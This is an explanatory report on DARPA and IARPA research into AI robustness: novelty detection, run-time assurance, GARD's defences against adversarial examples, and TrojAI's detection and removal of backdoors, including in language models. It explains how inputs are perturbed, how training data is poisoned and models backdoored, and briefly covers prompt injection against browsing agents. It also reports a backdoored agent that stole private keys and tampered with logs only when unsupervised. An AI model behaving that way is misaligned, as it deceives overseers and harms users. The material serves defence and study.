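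The agents had to recognise a change, characterise it and act on it, and the call set separate measures for recognition and response. One of its examples is a poker game in which sevens become wild, meaning that they can stand for any card. Suppose this happens at hand 101, and soon afterwards an opponent holding two kings and a seven beats the agent's two pairs, which would be impossible under the original rules. If the agent reports a change after hand 106, it has needed six examples. A report at hand 60 would have been a false alarm. To characterise the change properly, the agent has to identify the sevens as what changed, not just notice that it has started to lose.

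Evaluators score the response by tracking how well the agent plays as it sees more hands under the new rule. If it won 60% of its games before the change, 40% just after it and 55% later on, it has recovered three-quarters of what it lost. The separate scores matter because an agent that constantly relearns from recent hands might recover without noticing that the rules had changed, and so would give a commander no warning.

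The University of Southern California and Purdue University used Monopoly with altered rules. DARPA allocated them $1.2 million, according to USC Viterbi's *Want to Teach an AI Novelty* (2020). UC Irvine's *ICS Researchers Receive $1.6M DARPA Grant to Advance Machine Learning* describes another team, led by SRI International. Separating agents from tests seems to have worked. Musliner, Pelican and colleagues, who built an agent called OpenMIND, thanked teams from two American universities, the Australian National University and the Naval Research Laboratory for making objective evaluation possible.

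Games suit this kind of research because their rules are complete, so an examiner can change one rule and know exactly what the right answer is. Outside a game, several things tend to change together, and people may disagree afterwards about what changed. DARPA planned to address this problem in the last phase, when the government team would test the agents on a military task using its own generator of unexpected situations.

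### What people still use

DARPA's web pages list CAML and SAIL-ON as complete. Assured Autonomy left a public collection of software tools, and some of its people and ideas went into a later DARPA programme that combines neural networks with explicit reasoning. Run-time assurance has the clearest path into use, largely because the programme did not have to persuade aviation regulators of the basic idea. A standard for monitoring complex functions on unmanned aircraft dates from 2017, and fighter aircraft have automatic systems that take over from the pilot to avoid hitting the ground, though these contain no machine learning. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) calls run-time assurance the most likely near-term way to certify advanced controllers.

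Newer systems often adjust a command slightly instead of switching to a backup. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes both approaches. The adjustment often relies on a function h that is positive when the vehicle is safe and zero at the limit. The controller permits only commands for which

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. In a simplified case, h is an aircraft's height above a minimum altitude and α is 0.1 per second. At 2,000 feet above the limit, the aircraft may descend at up to 200 feet per second, but at 100 feet above it, only at 10. The pilot keeps full control until the limit gets close. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports flight tests of a system based on this theory on an F-16, where it kept the aircraft within limits on altitude, location and acceleration. A human was flying in those tests, but the same system can supervise an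 AI pilot.

Regulators are moving more slowly on the neural networks themselves. In April 2023, Collins and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published a joint report on using formal methods to certify them. The following month, Cofer argued that the industry could already make progress with small networks that take a few numerical inputs, and with networks whose failure would do little harm. He did not think that networks that interpret camera images could yet meet the requirements for the most critical uses. An aircraft would need such networks to detect obstacles on its own.

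## GARD: DARPA's defence against deceptive inputs, from 2019

DARPA's GARD programme dealt with failures that somebody causes on purpose, whereas Assured Autonomy, CAML and SAIL-ON dealt with failures that can happen without an attacker. *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which announced the programme, gives the example of an altered stop sign that a self-driving car's software mistook for a 45 mph speed limit sign, although a human driver would still have stopped.

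Hava Siegelmann, the manager who started GARD, said that researchers had "rushed ahead, paying little attention to vulnerabilities". Bruce Draper, a computer-vision professor at Colorado State University, succeeded her. In the Open Source Initiative's *How to secure AI systems*, a 2023 podcast interview, he recalled that she had to leave DARPA unexpectedly and that he took over shortly before the research began.

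### How a small change fools a model

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a model gives a wrong answer. The alteration can be too small to notice, because a model adds up thousands of tiny effects. Take a linear classifier, one of the simplest kinds of model, and a picture of 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness x between 0 and 1. The classifier multiplies each brightness by a weight w and adds the results:

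score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀₀

If the score is above zero, the classifier reports a stop sign. Suppose the weights have an average size of 0.01, some positive and some negative, and the picture scores 1.5. An attacker who knows the weights darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.02 and brightens every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the score, and together they lower it by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02, or 2. The new score is −0.5, so the classifier no longer reports a stop sign, although no pixel has changed by more than a fiftieth of its range.

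Random changes of the same size would typically move the score by about 0.02, a hundredth as much as deliberate ones, because about half would raise it and half would lower it. This is why DARPA treated accidental noise as a separate problem.

Neural networks are nonlinear, but they respond roughly linearly to very small changes in their input. An attacker with a copy of the network can calculate which way to change each pixel. An attacker without a copy can send the system inputs and study the outputs, or can design the altered picture on a different model, since it might fool the target too. GARD covered all three methods.

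### What DARPA asked for

Under the 2019 call, GARD's tests would get harder over three phases. The first would test defences on a single sensor, such as one camera. The second would use several cameras or microphones and combinations of attacks. The third would add mixed inputs, such as sound with video, and attackers who knew everything about the model.

Some teams worked on theory. Those building defences had to protect systems that interpret still images, as well as audio, video or both. Most earlier researchers had altered digital images already inside the computer. DARPA also wanted defences against physical changes, such as a sticker on a sign, because protecting the computer's files doesn't stop the camera from photographing the sticker. Each phase was to include at least one test in the physical world. Teams could also study tampering with training data, including backdoors.

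Although DARPA funded it, GARD was basic research with little military content. In its call, DARPA ruled out attacks on military systems and work on military datasets. It also limited the teams to attacks already published in the research literature. The team building the testbed would add new attacks as other people published them. The limit kept the teams working on defence, but a defence could pass every test and still fail against an attack that an adversary had kept secret.

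The call set two scores for a defence. N is the system's accuracy when nobody attacks it, P is its accuracy under attack with no defence, B is its accuracy under attack with an existing defence, and M is its accuracy under attack with the new one:

recovery = (M − P) / (N − P)

improvement = (M − P) / (B − P)

Suppose an attack cuts a system's accuracy from 90% to 10%, an existing defence brings it back to 40%, and a new one brings it back to 50%. The new defence recovers 40 of the 80 lost points, a score of 0.5. The existing defence recovers 30, so the new one's improvement score is 40/30, or 1.33. These scores would meet the first-phase targets for images, which were more than 0.3 and 1.3, but not the second-phase targets of more than 0.7 and 2.

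The improvement targets for the last phase were strange because even a perfect defence could miss them. The target for images was a score above 3, but in this example a perfect defence would score only 80/30, or 2.67, because the existing defence already recovers more than a third of the lost accuracy. The target for sound and video was a score above 100, which is possible only if the existing defence recovers less than 1%. That may have been realistic in 2019, when few people had tried to defend audio systems, but meeting such a target depends as much on how weak the old defence is as on how well the new one works. DARPA said it would also consider other measures, including how much computing a defence needed.

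### Adversarial training and its limits

The call's example of an existing defence was adversarial training, which teaches a network with attacked pictures. For each training picture, the software searches for the permitted change that increases the network's error the most. It then adjusts the network to give the right answer for the altered picture, and moves on to the next one. In mathematical terms, it looks for the network settings θ that minimise the average, over all the training pictures, of

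max L(f(x + δ; θ), y), for changes δ no larger than ε

Here, x is the picture, y is the right answer, f is the network's answer and L measures how wrong that answer is. The limit ε is the most that any one pixel may change. Because the software looks for the worst change within that limit, the defence should work whichever method an attacker uses to find a change within it. The search slows training because the network has to process each picture many times.

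The more serious problem, as DARPA acknowledged in the call, is that the protection covers only the kind of change that ε describes. The defender therefore has to guess what kind of change the attacker will make. For example, a network might train on pictures in which every pixel can shift by up to 8 brightness levels out of 255. A small sticker leaves most pixels alone and changes a few by 100 levels or more, so the training doesn't cover it.

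Many other defences fail because the attacker can take them into account and needs to find only one route that the defender has missed. For example, if a system blurs each picture to remove small alterations, an attacker who knows this can calculate an alteration that still works after blurring. *Position* (2025), an argument about the limits of mathematically certified defences, describes a long cycle in which researchers propose a defence, others break it, and researchers then design a new defence against that attack.

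Publication is poor evidence that a defence works, because even expert reviewers can miss a weak one. *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (2023) describes an attack on a defence that a leading security venue had accepted. The attack reduced the defended model's accuracy to 0% and produced the attacker's chosen wrong answer 92% of the time. It could make large changes, of up to a quarter of each pixel's range, and the defence looked obviously insecure, so the result doesn't show that most defences are this weak.

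A weak test can make a defence look stronger than it is. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposed checking for this by modifying the defence so that a successful attack certainly exists, then seeing whether the original test finds one. If it doesn't, the test's failure to break the unmodified defence is very little evidence that the defence is robust.

### The tools GARD released

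GARD had about 15 partners. Universities did most of the work on defences, and companies did most of the testing. One team, from Intel and Georgia Tech, worked on object detection using what it called coherence techniques, according to I-Connect007's *Intel Joins GA Tech in Darpa Program to Mitigate Machine Learning Attacks*.

In December 2021, DARPA (2021) announced a public collection of the programme's tools. Draper compared the approach to cryptography, where specialists publish their methods so that others can try to break them. The main items were:

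- **Armory**, a testbed from the company Two Six Technologies, runs defences against known attacks in repeatable scenarios. Its datasets include satellite photographs, simulated driving and recorded speech.
- **The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART)** is a software library of attacks and defences for people building AI systems. IBM had created it before GARD, and the programme paid to extend it.
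- **APRICOT**, from the research organisation MITRE, is a set of photographs of adversarial patches, which are printed patterns designed to make object-detection software report something that isn't there.
- **Google's self-study collection** contains defences that are broken on purpose, so that researchers can practise finding the faults.

For APRICOT, MITRE's researchers printed patches designed to fool three object detectors and took more than 1,000 photographs of them in public places, from different distances and angles and in different light. Some patches still produced the intended false detection, occasionally on a detector they had not been designed for. But they were much less reliable outdoors than in digital images, where an attacker controls every pixel. Even so, an attack would not have to work every time to justify Draper's worry about self-driving cars.

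Researchers often believed that a defence would hold against many attacks, then found that a slight variation got past it. Google's collection addressed this habit, probably the field's worst, by giving GARD's teams broken defences to practise on. This may have helped them more than another defence would have, but DARPA's aim in 2019 had been to build defences that worked against whole classes of attack.

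### No general defence

GARD did not produce one. In March 2024, Matt Turek, by then deputy director of the office that ran GARD, said the programme had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against both noise patterns and physical attacks. That may well be true, but even the best available defence can fail often. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reported that DARPA had given some of GARD's tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office.

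Draper was more cautious, telling the Open Source Initiative that he did not think anyone could find a single defence that would be "perfect forever", in AI or in computer security generally. He hoped developers would build their systems with ART, so that when somebody found a better defence they could all install it quickly. That is a sensible approach to an arms race, but a more modest aim than the one in the call.

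Theory also fell short. Draper said it lagged behind practice, and that the field had nothing like the relationship between key length and security in cryptography. Without that, an engineer can report that a defence survived every attack tried, but usually can't say how much effort breaking it would take.

Tests by other researchers support Draper's caution. *Auto-ART* (2026), which reviews the field and describes new testing software, cites a benchmark that ran 16 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths. The models did worse than random guessing when scored on the most damaging attack each time. The review also covers AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Its inventors used it to retest more than 50 defended models and often found that the original tests had overstated accuracy by more than ten percentage points.

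The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal year 2024 and nothing for 2025, because the programme was ending on schedule.

### Image models in 2025 and 2026

Image defences have improved, but not to the level DARPA wanted. CIFAR-10 is a widely used set of small pictures in ten categories. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the most robust model on a public leaderboard correctly classifies 93.6% of CIFAR-10 test pictures under normal conditions and 75.28% when an attacker may shift every colour value by up to 8 levels out of 255. The best ordinary model gets 99.5% right, but this kind of attack typically reduces an undefended model to about zero. The defended model would therefore get roughly 0.76 on GARD's recovery score, while the target for the programme's last phase was above 0.95. The comparison is approximate because GARD's tests were different.

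Larger and more varied pictures are harder to defend. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) lists defended models that classify 70% to 79% of pictures correctly on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, but only 39% to 54% under AutoAttack, even though the attack could change each pixel value by at most 4 levels. The same models scored two to six percentage points higher under a weaker attack, so the choice of test still matters.

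Defended models are also less accurate on normal pictures. Bunzel compared 186 defended models from the leaderboard with undefended models of the same or a similar design. The average loss of accuracy ranged from 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the dataset and the type of attack. A film recommendation service has little reason to accept that loss. The maker of a self-driving car might, but a car that resists rare attacks and misreads more ordinary signs isn't obviously safer.

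More data alone will probably not solve the problem. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared vision models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images, and found that gains in robustness levelled off as the training sets grew. Larger models and careful data selection mattered more than the training method. Even the best models failed on images that people found easy.

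### Language models that see and read

Many people now show pictures to general-purpose AI systems and believe the answers. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) tested whether small alterations could mislead such systems. They altered eight photographs of well-documented historical events, including the Moon landing, and asked six commercial models five times each whether the pictures were real. Claude Opus 4.6 called them fake in 37.5% of its answers, GPT-5.4 in 67.5%, Grok 4.2 in 97.5% and a Gemini 3 model in 100%.

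The team also altered pictures of ten celebrities to make 90 test images. Four models failed to name the right person in 84% to 96% of cases, and named the person the researchers had chosen in 22% to 54%. Hiding someone's identity is evidently much easier than passing them off as a particular other person. The researchers had no access to the commercial models' internals and used only basic techniques that have been public for years, so a more determined attacker could presumably do better. The team called the robustness of vision a "largely unsolved" problem.

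Zhang and colleagues point out that none of this involves misalignment. A model that honestly describes the wrong picture is following its training, so teaching it to be more honest or to refuse harmful requests will not help. This is the clearest case for the kind of research GARD funded, even for people who worry mainly about AI systems pursuing the wrong aims.

Attackers can also deceive AI systems with written instructions. An AI agent that browses the web may read a page containing a hidden command and obey it, an attack known as prompt injection. *WARD* (2026) describes a guard model that looks for such commands in a page's code and screenshots. In tests on 1,700 samples from 13 datasets, WARD stopped most attacks, while several earlier guards let many through. It also did well against a program that kept adapting its attacks to the guard. However, the team that built WARD also designed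 the adaptive test, and image defences have often looked strong until outsiders attacked them.

GARD was preparing for attacks using adversarial examples, which researchers could produce at will but soldiers had not yet faced. Draper said criminals had fooled an AI-based malware detector as early as 2017. But DARPA (2025) stated that such attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings". That statement comes from a briefing for SABER, a later programme that tests battlefield AI by attacking it, and is compatible with Draper's if it refers only to military operations.

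### What became of the tools

Draper expected IBM to maintain ART and Two Six Technologies to maintain Armory after DARPA's funding ended. ART has done better than Armory, with about 1.9 million downloads by June 2026, including 27,716 in the previous 30 days, according to pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox*. The count includes repeated downloads by automated software tests, so the number of users is much smaller. The latest version dates from July 2025, though Good First Issue's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox* shows changes to the code as late as December 2025.

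Two Six Technologies replaced the original Armory with a simpler library, developed with support from DARPA and an Army contract, according to the company's *Armory-library*. In October 2025, the latest release listed in piwheels' *armory-library* was from June 2024, the year GARD ended. Draper had wanted an international community to continue the work without DARPA, but there is little sign of one for Armory.

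The Pentagon has kept part of the work going. According to *Adversarial AI Testing & Evaluation*, IBM and a testing programme in the Pentagon's AI office built HEART, an extension of ART for military testers. Its uses include drones and surveillance, the sort of application GARD had avoided. The piwheels page *heart-library* lists releases from April 2024 to July 2025. The defence connection gave the project a customer with a reason to pay for maintenance, which open-source projects often lack.

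Debian's *CVE-2026-31229* describes a security flaw in ART. One of ART's components loads model files without a standard safety restriction, so an attacker who supplies a malicious file for testing can run code on the tester's computer. The flaw affects versions up to 1.20.1, the latest release in June 2026. Testers who use that component to check models from outside suppliers are most at risk, because they have to open files they don't yet trust.

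## TrojAI: IARPA's search for hidden backdoors, 2019 to 2026

A model from an outside supplier can be dangerous even when its file contains no malicious code, because someone may have trained it to misbehave when it encounters a particular trigger. IARPA's TrojAI programme looked for ways to find these backdoors, or trojans. Unlike GARD's attackers, who alter the inputs to a sound model, TrojAI's attacker has altered the model itself and knows the trigger.

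IARPA asked for proposals in May 2019, and research began in 2020. In 2022 the agency extended the programme to more kinds of model and to the removal of backdoors. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), concludes that reducing the threat is feasible but not simple. Nobody can yet be sure of removing a backdoor completely, and the older ways of finding one fail on large language models. Kristopher Reese was the programme manager.

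### How a backdoor gets into a model

Attackers usually insert a backdoor by poisoning the training data. An attacker might add a small red polygon to some of the stop signs in a set of training pictures and label those signs as speed limit signs. A model trained on the full set classifies ordinary signs correctly but classifies a stop sign with the polygon as a speed limit sign.

In one experiment that Reese and colleagues describe, poisoning 0.1% of a language model's initial training data was enough for three of four kinds of attack to survive later safety training. An attacker who has a finished model can also insert a backdoor by editing its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. One team did this using 15 clean examples and their poisoned versions, and the resulting backdoors often worked nearly every time.

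IARPA chose to inspect finished models because the companies and government agencies that buy or download them rarely see the training data. Developers who do have the data may be unable to check it, because much of it comes from public collections too large to monitor. IARPA also points out that a backdoor can survive when somebody retrains a downloaded model for a new purpose. But an inspector who has only the finished model has no poisoned examples to study and doesn't know what the trigger looks like, or whether there is one.

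The threat was largely hypothetical, and it still is. TrojAI's researchers tried their detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack.

### Sealed tests

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its testing partners trained 19,264 models for the programme, about half of them with backdoors. The smallest had a few simple layers, and the largest were language models with 9 billion weights. NIST's *TrojAI Test and Evaluation Documentation* lists 27 sets of models, dated from June 2020 to December 2024, most of them for a separate round of testing.

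NIST usually divided each set into three parts. It published the first, with labels, so that teams could develop their detectors. It kept the second secret and used it for the official scores. It used the third, also secret, to check whether teams had tuned their detectors to the second through repeated submissions.

Each team packaged its detector and the software it needed into a single file and uploaded it. NIST's system copied the file to an isolated virtual machine, cut off the network, ran the detector on the secret models and posted the score on a public leaderboard. Teams could submit about every 12 hours. This setup stopped researchers from examining the secret models by hand, because IARPA wanted software that could work without their help. Outsiders could enter too, though fewer did than IARPA had hoped.

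Building fair test models was difficult. If a model often mistakes stop signs for speed limit signs, a detector can't easily tell whether somebody sabotaged it or just trained it badly. Even a well-trained model without a backdoor has adversarial examples, so a detector searching for a patch that changes the answer may well find one. NIST therefore tried to make its models accurate and resistant to adversarial examples. During training, it also put triggers on the wrong kinds of sign and kept the correct labels, so that a model would learn the intended rule and not just react to the polygon.

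The triggers became more varied over time. Some worked only in one colour or one part of the picture, and others tinted the whole image like a photo filter. A patch on a zebra made one object-detection model miss that zebra while still finding the others. In a simulated vehicle, the trigger was a pattern of movement. The vehicle drove at the obstacle it normally avoided when nearby objects flanked or tailed it.

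NIST also had to change how it scored the detectors. At first it used cross-entropy, which for each model is

loss = −ln(p)

where p is the probability the detector gave to the correct answer. A detector that always says 50% has an average loss of 0.69, and the early pass mark was half of that. The measure punishes confident mistakes severely. If a detector gives a clean model a 90% chance of having a backdoor, the loss is 2.3, but at 99.9% it is 6.9. Teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities, and learned to avoid extreme ones, which raised their scores without making them any better at telling the models apart. NIST later switched to ROC-AUC, which depends only on how well a detector ranks backdoored models above clean ones.

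### Weight analysis

One family of detectors examines a model's weights without running the model. Researchers take a collection of clean and backdoored models and calculate summary statistics for each layer, such as the smallest, largest and average weight and the spread of the weights. They train an ordinary classifier to use these statistics to distinguish backdoored models from clean ones, then apply it to the same statistics from new models.

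Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, explained one reason why this can work. In a typical image classifier, the last layer has a row of weights for each possible answer. If a trigger works on every kind of picture, the attacker's chosen answer has to accept a much wider range of inputs than the others, so its row tends to contain more positive weight. Suppose the rows for five answers add up to 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 and 4.8. Dixon's Q, a standard test for a single outlier, divides the gap next to the suspicious value by the whole range:

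Q = (4.8 − 2.2) / (4.8 − 1.9) = 0.90

A value this close to 1 marks the fifth answer as a likely target.

The order of the units in a neural network is arbitrary. Two networks can behave identically but store their weights in different orders, so a classifier that compares them position by position is comparing unrelated numbers. On networks trained from random starting points, sorting the weights by size raised one detector's ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for handwritten digits and from 0.44 to 0.90 for traffic signs. But in a TrojAI round whose models generally came from pre-trained networks, sorting lowered one design's score from 1.00 to 0.80. Models that start from the same pre-trained network already store their weights in much the same order, so sorting throws away useful information.

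This also means weight analysis had an advantage in some later rounds, where NIST made many models by retraining the same few public ones. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that detection is much easier when models share a starting point, because the inspector can study what retraining changed.

The method is fast. A detector from the International Computer Science Institute checked all the models in most rounds in less than an hour. However, it needs labelled examples of the right kind of model, and it tends to do worse on large models, which have more room to hide a change. It also gives only a probability, so a buyer who wants to confront a supplier would have no trigger to show them.

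### Trigger inversion

The other family of detectors tries to reconstruct the trigger. For an image model, the software takes a few clean pictures and picks an answer that the attacker might want. It adds the same random patch to each picture and calculates how to change the patch to make that answer more likely. It makes a small change and repeats the process many times, while keeping the patch small. In one common form, it looks for the patch that minimises

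average error for the chosen answer + λ × size of the patch

where λ sets how much a large patch counts against the result. If a small patch makes the model give the chosen answer for nearly every picture, the model probably has a backdoor. Adversarial training uses a similar search, but there the software can make a different change to each picture. Here, one patch has to work on all of them.

The software may have to try every possible answer, which takes a long time. Researchers at Purdue University, part of the contractor Peraton's team, wrote K-Arm, a program that works on one answer at a time and favours answers whose patch is small or shrinking quickly. It cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with two earlier methods. Scanning object-detection models was harder still, because one picture can contain many objects. Existing scanners took about 50 hours per model, but the competition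 allowed only 10 minutes. Purdue's ODSCAN dropped unpromising parts of the search early and finished in a few hundred seconds.

Text poses a different problem, since nobody can change a word by a small amount. One of Purdue's detectors gets round this by treating the unknown trigger word as a blend of every word in the vocabulary. Word i has an adjustable score sᵢ, and its share of the blend is

wᵢ = exp(sᵢ / T) / [exp(s₁ / T) + exp(s₂ / T) + …]

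T is called the temperature. If two words score 2 and 1, the first makes up 73% of the blend when T is 1 and more than 99% when T is 0.2. The detector starts with a high temperature so it can adjust the blend smoothly, then lowers it until the blend is close to a single real word.

A reconstructed trigger is better evidence than a probability that a model has a backdoor, but people can't always recognise it. Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute used image-generating AI to make reconstructed triggers clearer, and entered the results in a 2024 competition with 100 human judges. The clownfish was recognised by 92% of the judges, but the strawberry by only 17% and the wood-grain texture by 5%.

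Attackers can also design backdoors to resist the search. Researchers at Indiana University, also on Peraton's team, changed how a model responds to inputs near the trigger. The backdoor still worked, but the usual search missed it. A good score against NIST's backdoors is therefore weak evidence that a detector would catch a backdoor made by an attacker who has studied the detectors.

### Results by type of model

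In the first four image rounds, from June 2020 to February 2021, the best trigger-inversion detectors had ROC-AUC scores of 0.91 to 0.93. In four text rounds later in 2021, they scored 0.92 to 0.95. The table gives the best scores Reese and colleagues report for each family in some later rounds.

| Task and date of round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion and related methods |
|---|---|---|
| Three text tasks, January 2022 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
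| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Game-playing agents, July 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Game-playing agents, August 2023 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Android malware detection, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Network traffic analysis, February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

Neither family was always better, and a method's score could depend heavily on the test. In the two object-detection rounds, one weight-analysis method scored 0.96 in August 2022 but no more than 0.56 the following February, when NIST used a wider range of pictures and model designs.

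Even a score above 0.9 may not be good enough in practice. Half of NIST's models had backdoors, but the share among models that an agency might download is presumably far smaller. Suppose it is one in 1,000, and a detector catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. Out of 10,000 models, it would correctly flag nine and wrongly flag 999. An agency could use such a detector to choose models for closer study, but could hardly reject every flagged model.

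Detectors also became too specialised. When NIST and its partners ran detectors from each of three image rounds on the models from the other two, many did well only on models from their own round. The Purdue group's detectors gradually became more general, and its February 2021 entries also did well on the August 2020 models. Detectors often scored better on the published models than on the secret ones, as expected, but they did about equally well on the two secret sets, so teams had apparently not exploited their repeated submissions.

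IARPA benefited measurably from paying rival teams. When the testers combined 17 detectors from three teams for the December 2020 round, the average loss was 0.08 to 0.23 lower than when they combined detectors from any one team, evidently because the teams made different mistakes.

### Flaws that nobody planted

The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, one of the testing partners, examined clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors had wrongly flagged as backdoored. These made up 4% to 14% of the clean models in nine of the first 12 rounds.

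One possible explanation is a natural trojan, IARPA's term for a shortcut that a model learns from its training data without anyone intending it. For example, if nearly every cow in the training pictures stands on grass, a model may rely on the grass to recognize cows. An attacker who discovers this could exploit it much like a planted trigger.

The laboratory found some patterns among the misjudged models but couldn't establish what caused them. These models had often received stronger adversarial training than other clean models, so a defence against altered inputs may make false alarms about backdoors more likely. In one text round, half of the misjudged models were trained on the same collection of grocery reviews, one of 11 collections that NIST used. The models may have learned bad shortcuts from it, or it may have been unlike the data used to develop the detectors.

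Purdue's Ex-Ray program tries to tell natural triggers from planted ones. It works out which of a model's internal features distinguish two kinds of object, such as cats and dogs. If a patch that makes the model classify cats as dogs relies on many of the same features, perhaps because it resembles a dog's muzzle, Ex-Ray treats it as natural. Adding Ex-Ray to an existing scanner improved accuracy by 17% to 41%.

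A working trigger does not prove that anyone planted it. This may not matter much to someone who only wants a reliable model, because the flaw needs fixing either way, but it matters a great deal to an intelligence agency that has to decide whether a supplier sabotaged the model.

### Language models

TrojAI began work on large language models after Meta released the weights of its LLaMA models in 2023. For the April 2024 round, NIST retrained a model with about 7 billion weights to give a fixed response to a trigger phrase. It published 12 models and kept 12 secret. The best detectors from four teams each scored a perfect 1.0.

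The task was easier than it sounds because a detector could find a trigger by looking for phrases the model had memorised. One trigger, "mercury laboratory thermometer", appeared so often in training that the model would supply the last two words whenever it was given the first.

BAIT, Purdue's successful entry, looked for the response instead. When a model learns to give a fixed response, each word of it strongly predicts the next, even without the trigger. BAIT takes a set of ordinary prompts, starts the answer to each with the same token (a word or part of a word) and calculates the average probability of each possible next token. It follows the most likely ones, then repeats the process with every other starting token in the vocabulary. In one test, the planted response was a line praising someone called Michael. When its answers have to begin with "Michael", the backdoored model tends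 to continue with the same praise whether the question is about cooking, football or tax. BAIT detects that consistency, which an ordinary model would not show.

BAIT also did well outside the competition, when its inventors tested it on 125 language models, including three OpenAI models they had retrained through the company's public service. Its average ROC-AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for older methods. But BAIT depends on the backdoor producing a fixed response, so it has much less to detect when a backdoor makes a model write insecure code in many different ways.

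All four top detectors scored perfectly in the April 2024 round, which included only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. When the Software Engineering Institute tried them on 12 models whose backdoors had missed that standard, results varied widely and in the worst case fell to about chance. The sample was small, but the finding is worrying because a backdoor that works only occasionally can still do plenty of damage if thousands of people use the model.

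Results were more reassuring in an earlier question-answering round, where the institute tested every detector on models whose backdoors mostly scored between 0.1 and 0.4 for effectiveness, below the official minimum of 0.75. The median fall in ROC-AUC was less than 0.05. The detectors may have performed better because those models were much smaller and did a single task.

NIST's next language models, in October 2024, had subtler backdoors. When triggered, one model answered the question correctly and then advertised a made-up product related to it. It generated advertisements that were not in its training data, so there was no fixed sentence to find. Other researchers have planted backdoors triggered by a subject, such as computer science, rather than by particular words.

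Because of these developments, Reese and colleagues call large models an "unsolved security challenge" despite the perfect scores. There are too many possible inputs to search, and an attacker can use an idea or the course of a conversation as the trigger. Reese and colleagues think this makes the traditional methods obsolete.

Some newer defences check a model while it runs. Chain-of-Scrutiny asks a language model to set out its reasoning and looks for answers that don't follow from it, since a backdoor may take the model straight from the trigger to the response. PeerGuard has several AI agents check one another's reasoning in a similar way. These methods don't need access to the weights, so they can work with commercial models, but they assume that the backdoor leaves a visible gap in the reasoning. In one demonstration, a backdoored agent stole private keys and tampered with the logs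 only when it judged that nobody was supervising it, a trigger that an inspector can't reconstruct as a word or a patch.

### Looking inside a language model

The Software Engineering Institute also tested whether a language model's internal activity shows that a backdoor is active. It used 40 of the models NIST had trained for the April 2024 round, including some that had not qualified. For each backdoor, the researchers gave the model texts with and without the trigger and recorded the activity at the last token, after each of the model's 32 layers. This activity is a long list of numbers, or vector. They then built a linear probe, a very simple detector, from the difference between two averages:

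d = average vector with the backdoor active − average vector with it inactive

To check a new text, the probe multiplies the text's vector v by d, number by number, and adds the results. A high total means the backdoor is probably active.

At the best layer for each backdoor, the probes had a mean ROC-AUC of 0.935 and a median of 0.993. They usually reached their full accuracy by about the fourth layer. The researchers got the same averages when they added the trigger's last word to the harmless texts, so the probes were not just detecting that word.

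The position of the response in the training examples made the biggest difference. The mean was 0.998 when the response always came immediately after the trigger, but 0.865 when it could come anywhere later in the text. This is probably because a model that has to respond immediately must already be preparing the response at the last token of the trigger, where the probe is applied. Otherwise, the model can prepare it later.

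These probes can't find an unknown backdoor, because the researchers needed to know the trigger to build them. They also tried a method that doesn't need labelled examples, which breaks a model's activity down into recognisable features such as quantity or music. The trigger changed which features were active in a smaller question-answering model, but so did a harmless word, and the researchers could not isolate the backdoor.

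### Removing a backdoor

Throwing away a large model because of one backdoor is expensive, so TrojAI's last year included rounds on repair. NIST scored each repaired model on what it called fidelity:

fidelity = [(A₀ − A₁) / A₀] × (C₁ / C₀)

A is the attack's success rate and C is the model's accuracy on normal inputs; 0 marks values before the repair and 1 marks values after it. If a repair cuts the attack's success rate from 80% to 20% and the model's accuracy from 90% to 81%, the score is 0.75 × 0.9, or 0.675. A clean model has no backdoor to remove, so its score depends only on how much accuracy it keeps.

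One approach, called selective amnesia, trains the model on clean examples with random labels until it loses both the backdoor and its ability to do its proper task. The defender then retrains it on the task with a small number of correctly labelled examples. Since none of these contains the trigger, the backdoor should not return.

SRI International had the most impressive result for images. Its software compares a model's internal activity on each new picture with its activity on 300 reference pictures, and corrects anything a trigger appears to have caused. Reese and colleagues give its fidelity as 0.94 in one place and 0.97 in another, compared with 0.52 for deleting suspicious weights. But SRI had trained the software on 288 similar models, half of them with known backdoors. The software also leaves the backdoor in the model, so it protects the model only while it is running.

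Repairing language models went badly. NIST measured their general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. On a leaderboard with entries up to December 2024, the best fidelity was 0.52, and the attack still succeeded 66% of the time after that repair. An entry that changed nothing would have had a fidelity of about 0.43, because the leaderboard's averages imply that nine of the 21 models were clean. The entry that lowered the attack's success rate the most, to about 41%, also lowered the MMLU score to 25%, which is what guessing would achieve on four-option questions.

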